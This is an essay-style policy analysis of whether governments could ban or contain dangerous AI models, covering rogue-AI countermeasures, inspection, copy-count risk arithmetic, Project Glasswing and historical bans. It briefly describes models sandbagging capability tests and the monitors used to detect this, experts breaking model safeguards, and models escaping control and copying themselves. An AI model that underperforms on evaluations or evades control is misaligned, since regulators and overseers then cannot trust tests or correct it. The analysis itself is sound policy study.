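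If a dangerous model spread around the world, governments would have few good options. In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three extreme ones: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools that would fight the rogue system. He concludes that none is likely to be reliable. The pulses could wreck power grids and provoke nuclear retaliation, while a shutdown would cripple essential services and probably be incomplete. The AI tools seem more promising, but they are speculative and might themselves escape control. Vermeer therefore emphasises prevention and planning with other countries before a crisis.

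His study covers only measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres. Cloud companies and governments acting together might do much better against a model that needs expensive servers, especially if they had rehearsed. They would also have to identify the threat. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A central need was to work out who was responsible. A government that cannot tell an escaped model from a rival's weapon does not know whether to ask the rival for help or threaten to retaliate.

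### The price of giving a model up

A government that can switch a model off may still be afraid to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system, yet find stopping it increasingly difficult because it has no workable alternative. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 was relatively easy to bear because it lasted eighteen days and customers could use Anthropic's older models instead. An order covering every capable model would leave them without a substitute.

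OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. The sacrifices were hypothetical, and OpenAI's researchers are not typical workers, but their answers suggest how strongly other professions might object to a ban once agents became equally useful to them.

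Dependence on AI becomes harder to undo if people forget how to do the work themselves. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people lose skills much faster than they regain them. In this model, a society that delegated a task to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. This seems far too pessimistic, because people can learn from books, recordings and foreign experts, and the prediction still needs testing. Even if recovery is faster, the paper's practical advice still applies: organisations could hold "fire drills" in which staff work without AI, much as American aviation regulators encourage pilots to fly by hand.

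Armed forces are likely to be the hardest users to persuade to give up their models. A hospital can return to its old methods if every other hospital does the same, but an army also has to trust that its enemies have given up their models. Without that trust, countries may refuse to join a ban or may leave it. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. Armed forces publish little about how far they rely on AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons instead of trying to restrict the pace of AI. If some of those preparations used advanced models, the United States would lose more under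 a later ban.

A ban can still work when people depend on what it prohibits. Refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans used chlorofluorocarbons in 1987, when governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to restrict these chemicals to protect the ozone layer. The protocol succeeded because it reduced production over several years, industry developed substitutes, and essential uses such as asthma inhalers got temporary exemptions. A ban on training more capable models could be easier still, since users would keep the models they had. Barnett favours such a ban for this reason, provided that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous. Under such a ban, people would forgo future benefits, which they generally resent less than losing something they use every day.

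### AI on the enforcer's side

Inspectors could use models to read a company's code, compare its electricity bills with its declared work, and search shipping records for missing chips. Much of this work is tedious, and governments lack the staff to do it thoroughly.

AI would probably help inspectors most by reducing false alarms. Suppose they have to check 20,000 data centres, ten of which are secretly used for banned training. A tool that catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would produce about 209 alarms, of which fewer than one in twenty would be real. If a better model could cut the false alarms to 20 by checking each case against other records, almost a third of the remaining alarms would be real. Inspectors would then need access to only 29 sites, which rival governments might allow, though they would probably refuse access to 209.

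Inspectors can only use models to analyse the records they have. In a country that shares nothing, they would have little to give their models, while a secret programme could use its own models to plan purchases and invent cover stories.

Bans defined by tested capability are also vulnerable, because they work only if the tests show what a model can do. AISI has confirmed that models can subtly underperform when instructed to, which is known as sandbagging. A developer could use this to keep a model that should be banned below the legal threshold. AISI tried to detect sandbagging with monitors that read a model's answers and reasoning, and with probes that examine its internal activity. The probes worked well on small models, but both methods were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task. AISI had not caught any model sandbagging without being instructed to.

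Other AISI results suggest that greater capability does not automatically favour the defender. Across the models AISI compared, general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well safeguards resisted attempts to bypass them. The developer's effort mattered more. An expert needed ten minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break those of another released six months later.

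If a ban's capability limit also applies to inspectors, a state that cheats will have better models than they do. Exempting inspectors would solve this, but other countries might see the exemption as permission for one government to keep the most powerful model in the world. Even under the limit, the enforcer would still have one large advantage, which is access to computing power. Vermeer notes that a tool for hunting a rogue AI could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find computing power wherever it could.

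No study appears to have directly compared how much AI helps enforcers and violators. AI probably helps enforcers more where they already have access, because they can examine far more material than before. When the violator is a hostile state with closed borders, AI seems likely to help it at least as much as the enforcer.

### Changes that governments cannot undo

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and judges how hard each would be to reverse. He considers five almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new paradigms or greater use of inference, and the development, release or autonomous spread of catastrophically dangerous models. He rates six as difficult, including public dependence on AI and the failure of research restrictions. He thinks governments could reverse the other four, which include lobbying by AI companies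 and states' refusal to admit inspectors.

The ratings are his own judgements, and the one for algorithmic progress may be too pessimistic. Published methods remain available, but people also need skill and equipment to use them. In the 2000s the United States spent years relearning how to make Fogbank, a material for nuclear warheads, because the experienced staff had left and the records were poor. Chips also wear out, so a hidden stock would gradually shrink if governments controlled all new production. Models that can do research would weaken both limits, because a saved copy could preserve the skill and help its owner get more from old chips.

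More troublingly, Barnett claims that governments may pass a point of no return without noticing. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. *The date of AI Takeover*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that people could lose the ability to reduce the risk years before any dramatic milestone.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. The company said in August that its models had not reached this threshold. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were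 low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the threshold for dramatic acceleration has also been crossed. Anthropic's stock-market filing said only that the company "may imminently meet" that threshold.

Outsiders with unusually good access issued a public warning sixteen weeks after the date of those models. Even then the answer was uncertain, because the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 spans two. A government that waited for a clearer result would give the company time to train another model.

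The case also counts against Barnett in one respect, because outsiders found a warning sign while Anthropic could still stop. Crossing the threshold did not make a ban impossible. But the public could not see the evidence, and Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended withholding it partly because publishing it might give competitors "a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Regulators would therefore need confidential access to see such a threshold coming.

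### The case for slower change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower transformation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people and institutions take decades to adapt to a powerful technology, as factories did with electricity. They also expect defenders to benefit from AI, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers do. They would rather make society resilient than try to stop capabilities from spreading.

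Their argument is most convincing about dependence. If hospitals, banks and ministries adopt AI slowly, they will keep their old procedures and skills for longer, and a government can wait without making a later ban much more disruptive. The argument is less convincing about automated research, because an AI company can use its own model without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, 62 per cent more than in September. Slow adoption by law-abiding institutions is also weak evidence of how fast a criminal group or a secret state programme would move.

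Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Barnett that a capability is very hard to contain once many people can produce it. Barnett concludes that governments must act before that happens, while Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should rely on other defences. The choice depends largely on how much damage one uncontrolled model could do. Defences against ordinary cyberattacks can be worthwhile even if they fail fairly often, but defences against a model that could cause a catastrophe on its own would have to work almost every time.

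A point of no return that nobody can see could also justify almost any restriction at almost any time. *Radical Optionality* objects that precaution gives governments little guidance about what to regulate, may drive development to countries with less oversight, and delays useful inventions. It proposes that governments instead prepare to regulate. Barnett's immediate recommendations are similar. He wants governments to track chips, develop monitoring equipment, require companies to report their models' capabilities, and begin talks between the United States and China, none of which requires a halt. Even OpenAI, which is trying to build an automated researcher, says the law should require AI companies to publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up their work.

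## What an imperfect ban can still achieve

Copies of a banned model will probably survive on private disks, and inspectors may miss a small hidden data centre. The value of such a ban depends on who obeys it, but also on how many people keep the model, how likely each is to do serious damage with it, and what everyone else does with the time gained. Many people conclude from the gaps in enforcement that a ban would be pointless. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who expects a US ban on open weights to stop only legitimate American users, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". Peng may be right about who would obey, but the other factors still matter.

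### How the risk changes with the number of copies

Suppose n people or organisations hold a banned model, and each has a probability p of causing a disaster with it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does so is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one disaster that year is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table shows what happens if a ban reduces the number of holders from a million to a thousand. The values of p are illustrative, since nobody knows the figure for any real model.

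| Yearly chance per holder | Chance of a disaster, 1,000,000 holders | Chance of a disaster, 1,000 holders | Expected disasters a year, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.1% | 1 and 0.001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Near 100% | 9.5% | 100 and 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 | Near 100% | Near 100% | 10,000 and 10 |

A thousand copies escape in every row, but the ban almost eliminates the risk of disaster in the top row and leaves a disaster practically certain in the bottom row. Even in the bottom row, the ban reduces the expected number of disasters from 10,000 a year to ten. That would be an enormous improvement if each disaster were a costly fraud or a day-long outage of a hospital's computers, but ten a year would still be intolerable if each one could kill millions of people.

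The risk also adds up over time. If each holder has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, the chance of at least one disaster among a thousand holders is 9.5 per cent in one year and 63 per cent over ten.

When p is small, the risk depends almost entirely on n times p. A model that gives would-be attackers skills they now lack could raise p tenfold, and the ban would then have to leave only a tenth as many holders to keep the risk the same. A more capable model could also make each disaster so much worse that even a risk of 0.1 per cent a year would be too high.

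The calculation so far treats all holders as equally dangerous, which overstates the ban's effect. Most people who give up a model when the law requires it would never have misused it. Suppose 100 of the million holders each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a year, and the rest each have a one-in-ten-million chance. The total risk is about 67 per cent. A ban that removes 999,000 ordinary holders and none of the dangerous hundred lowers it only to 63 per cent. If the ban also stops fifty of the hundred, the risk falls to just under 40 per cent.

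Some dangerous people would give up, though. MacCarthy argues that they would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on a large company's cloud servers, and that a US ban could reach both. Criminals can get round such a ban, but they need some skill and risk getting caught. This would discourage an impulsive or incompetent attacker far more than an intelligence service.

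### Delay as time to prepare

A ban that eventually fails may still be worthwhile if it gives people time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time gap between the most advanced models and those that anyone can get. During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can build defences against it.

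Toner was responding to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards. She doesn't object to these measures in themselves, but thinks they cannot work indefinitely because reproducing any given capability keeps getting cheaper. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Governments could begin by guarding enrichment plants, but the controls would become more invasive and less effective until governments were watching everyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

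According to Toner, governments and companies can lengthen the buffer in two ways. They can delay a capability from becoming widely available, or they can recognise earlier that it is coming, for instance by testing how much a model helps novices with biological weapons. Toner supports limited restrictions to delay wide availability.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given capability. In the formula above, a ban reduces n, while adaptation reduces p or the damage each disaster does. These effects multiply, so if a ban leaves a tenth as many holders and better defences make each one a tenth as likely to succeed, a small risk falls a hundredfold.

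For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the lag of four to seven months between closed and open models as the time defenders have to prepare. A rule that held back open releases for another year would roughly triple that time. However, no rule on future releases would help if someone discovered a technique that suddenly made existing models much better at hacking, which Toner warns could happen.

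### What defenders did with Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld it from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Nobody had banned the model, but its restricted release is the best available test of whether defenders use the time a delay gives them.

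The head start lasted at least a few months. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale only nine weeks after the announcement, but with safeguards against hacking. In July the British and American institutes examined the open-weight Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an overall score of 32.2 per cent for K3, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models.

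Moonshot then slowed its own progress somewhat by removing cyber-related data from the training of K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained without the precautions (The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). Nobody outside the company has verified these scores, and K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor.

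Mozilla used the delay to fix vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes its announcement that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. An earlier Claude model had led to fixes for 22. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called such defects "finite" and said defenders could at last find them all, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. If he is right, the benefit will outlast the restriction, because an attacker who later gets an equally good model will find fewer vulnerabilities. But programmers keep writing new code, which will have its own flaws.

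The totals for other partners are large but count only flaws found. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports more than ten thousand serious flaws after the first month. A later survey of some partners counted at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

Repairs are easier to follow in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws that all its Claude models have found in such software. By 2 November the models had flagged 37,966 suspected flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, some without an outside review, to 680 projects. It knew that maintainers had patched 629 of these, about one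 in eight, and a patch protects only the users who install it.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has been checking these claims. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed public ledger, 15 more than in early September. The dashboard's total of fixed flaws rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same two months. Garrity had complained in September that the two records did not match. Even at the dashboard's faster rate, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the flaws Anthropic has already reported.

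This backlog probably overstates the danger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess the rest.

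Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and he doubts that Mythos Preview was ever as dangerous as the company implied. But most attackers did not have the model, so their inactivity is weak evidence of what they would have done with it. The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He denies that the model finds flaws better than other models do, and criticises Anthropic for asking the public to trust unpublished data. If he is right, withholding the model helped defenders very little. Independent tests suggest otherwise, at least for carrying out attacks. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks.

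Much of the delay in repairs comes from a shortage of people to confirm each flaw, write a report, design a patch and test it. By May several maintainers had told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Companies repairing their own code with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)). A government that used a ban to gain time would also have to pay for repairs, or organisations with large security teams would get most of the benefit.

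### Harms that allow preparation

Delay is useful for protecting software, because defenders can use the same model as attackers to find a flaw, and one patch can protect everyone who installs it. Industrial equipment is harder to protect, because a power company cannot always stop a plant to update its controls, and the manufacturer may no longer exist. Toner suggests training infrastructure operators and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack.

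Preparing for engineered diseases takes longer. Toner mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring outbreaks and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also recommend stricter DNA screening, along with stronger security for infrastructure and tougher conditions for releasing more capable models. Governments could organise screening and stockpiles within a year or two. A delay of four to seven months would not be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine against a new disease. The first widely used Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months, a record, to go from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency approval, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer.

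People also have to know what they are preparing for. If developers discover a model's dangerous ability only when somebody uses it, there is no buffer. Toner also does not expect adaptation to work as well against models that escape human control, because nobody has experience with machines more capable than people. A system that could copy itself and act alone might get around defences that would stop a human attacker. Delay would help against such systems mainly if researchers used it to learn how to control them.

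A careful, law-abiding company will almost certainly never deliberately start a pandemic, so taking a model away from it does little to prevent one. But the same company could accidentally lose control of a dangerous autonomous model, so taking such models away from lawful users would reduce that risk considerably, even if some criminals kept their copies.

### What earlier bans changed

Governments have long banned things they could not eliminate. The results have depended partly on whether the banned thing is a physical object, whether outsiders can see it, how useful it is and how many people have it.

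| Object of the ban | Physical? | Visible? | Useful to the public? | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, and they need scarce material | Production plants usually are | No | A few states |
| Biological weapons | Yes, but organisms multiply | Laboratories look like medical ones | No, though related research is | A few states, perhaps some groups |
| Copied music and films | No | Public sites are, private copies are not | Yes | Tens of millions of people |
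| Published weights | No, but running them takes chips | Public sites are, private copies are not | Yes | Anyone who has downloaded them |
| Large training runs | Yes, because they need many chips | Large sites are | Indirectly | A few companies |

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but even today only nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, seems to have helped keep the number low, even though it did not stop India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined, or North Korea, which left and tested a bomb in 2006. American protection also helped, by giving several allies less reason to build bombs.

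The effort behind that result included an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* It attributes the treaty's partial enforceability to a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that nuclear-style verification is no longer sufficient for AI because people can run capable models on local hardware. This is true of models with published weights, but chips remain a bottleneck for large training runs as long as those runs need many of them.

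The ban on biological weapons has a worse record, mainly because of the secret Soviet programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. The ban failed to restrain the state with the largest programme, while countries that complied had given up their own weapons.

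*Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* nevertheless concludes that the ban probably made biological weapons much less important in world affairs. In recent times only Syria had claimed to possess them, and scientists could not admit to working on them. The lack of claims is weak evidence, since countries might hide weapons they have. But a weapon that no army can openly test, train with or recruit for is less likely to become a normal part of war. Countries also gave up fairly little by joining the convention. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because its generals had better alternatives. A model that could win wars or double an economy's growth would be much harder to give up.

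Copyright enforcement is a closer comparison for published weights. The file-sharing service Napster had about 26 million users when American courts forced it to stop distributing copyrighted music in 2001. Many of them moved to Kazaa, LimeWire and later BitTorrent. American record companies took legal action against more than 30,000 people, but copying continued.

Later enforcement against online piracy persuaded some people to pay. American authorities closed Megaupload, a large file-hosting site, in January 2012. The economists Brett Danaher and Michael Smith estimated that this raised the digital revenues of two film studios by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent over the next 18 weeks. When British internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay in the same year, Danaher, Smith and colleagues found little change in legal viewing, because people mostly moved to other sources. But after the providers blocked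 19 sites together in 2013, people who had used those sites used paid streaming services about 12 per cent more.

Cheap, convenient ways to get music legally probably did at least as much to reduce illegal copying as the courts did. A ban on an open-weight model would likewise work better if the model's users had a good legal alternative. The comparison is less helpful for catastrophic risks, because a music company can prosper despite millions of illegal copies as long as enough people pay.

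### The gun-control analogy

MacCarthy compares Peng's argument with the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He replies that governments around the world have banned guns anyway, with great benefits for public safety. He wants to ban only dangerous open-weight models that have failed a safety assessment, and calls a general ban on open-weight models a terrible idea. The narrower ban would drive the dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies and users would have little reason to seek them out.

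The usual example is Australia, which banned most semi-automatic rifles and bought back about 650,000 guns after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996. The country had 13 mass shootings with at least five deaths in the 18 years before the ban and none in the decade after. Researchers still disagree about how much the law reduced other gun deaths, which were already falling. But the policy did not have to remove every gun to be worthwhile, because one gun can kill only a limited number of people and each gun removed may save someone.

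The analogy works well for AI models whose misuse causes many separate, limited harms. Fraud, harassment and ordinary hacking would probably all decrease if fewer people had the best tools for them. The analogy is much weaker for a model that could help one person kill millions, since the remaining copies would matter more than the ones the police had collected. Someone who hid a model could also make a thousand copies overnight, which a gun owner can't do with a rifle. Australia is an island whose customs officers can check for guns, whereas a file can enter a country over any internet connection. MacCarthy proposes to solve the problem of jurisdiction by working with China, but neither country can copy Australia's success by acting alone.

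### The costs of strict enforcement

A ban's early gains may be easier to achieve than its later ones. Orders to repositories and cloud companies might reduce the number of people holding a model from a million to a thousand. If each holder had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, reducing the thousand to ten would lower the yearly chance of disaster from 9.5 per cent to 0.1 per cent. But the police would not know who the thousand were, and to find them they might have to search private computers or require every chip to report what it was running. Most of the people they watched would never have had the model. Many voters might accept this surveillance to prevent a pandemic, but far fewer would accept it to prevent fraud.

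A ban would also harm lawful users. AISI notes that organisations can run open-weight models privately, adapt them, and rely on them without worrying that a provider will change or withdraw them. Researchers also need access to weights for some safety work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) stresses the effect on poorer countries. It cites 2024 research that found only 39 countries had public cloud regions, and only 30 of those had the specialised chips that AI uses. Organisations elsewhere can run smaller open models on ordinary servers, but without these models they would have to send their data to foreign companies.

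Gomes also expects restrictions to push people towards channels that nobody monitors. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy Gartner, 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their employer had prohibited. That figure includes organisations that only suspected it, and a criminal ban would deter more people than a workplace rule. Still, the survey suggests that many otherwise law-abiding people will ignore a ban on something useful if they see little harm in using it. Gomes thinks auditors could see more of the activity under a restriction if governments also offered subsidised access to monitored cloud services. But he would rather let developers distribute weights widely and build the monitoring into the hardware that runs them.

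Strict enforcement could also concentrate power in the few companies and governments that keep access. Anthropic's programme for vetted security professionals, as revised in October 2026, has three tiers. The least restricted is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member. Vetting is a reasonable way to keep a dangerous tool from criminals, but it also gives one company and one government a say in whose power grid gets the best protection, and other countries may not accept that for long.

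Dries Buytaert, who founded the web publishing software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that a government should block a model's release only if it has clear evidence of two things. The model would have to make mass-casualty or similarly severe harm much easier than existing tools do, and blocking it would have to meaningfully reduce the danger instead of shifting access to another country. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he thought one eventually would.

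The second condition will often be harder to prove, because a government can rarely know before a ban what foreign developers will release next. If it waits until a foreign equivalent appears, a ban will no longer achieve much. It could instead block a release for a fixed period, publish what it hopes defenders will repair in that time, and extend the ban only if defenders are making progress and no equivalent is available elsewhere.
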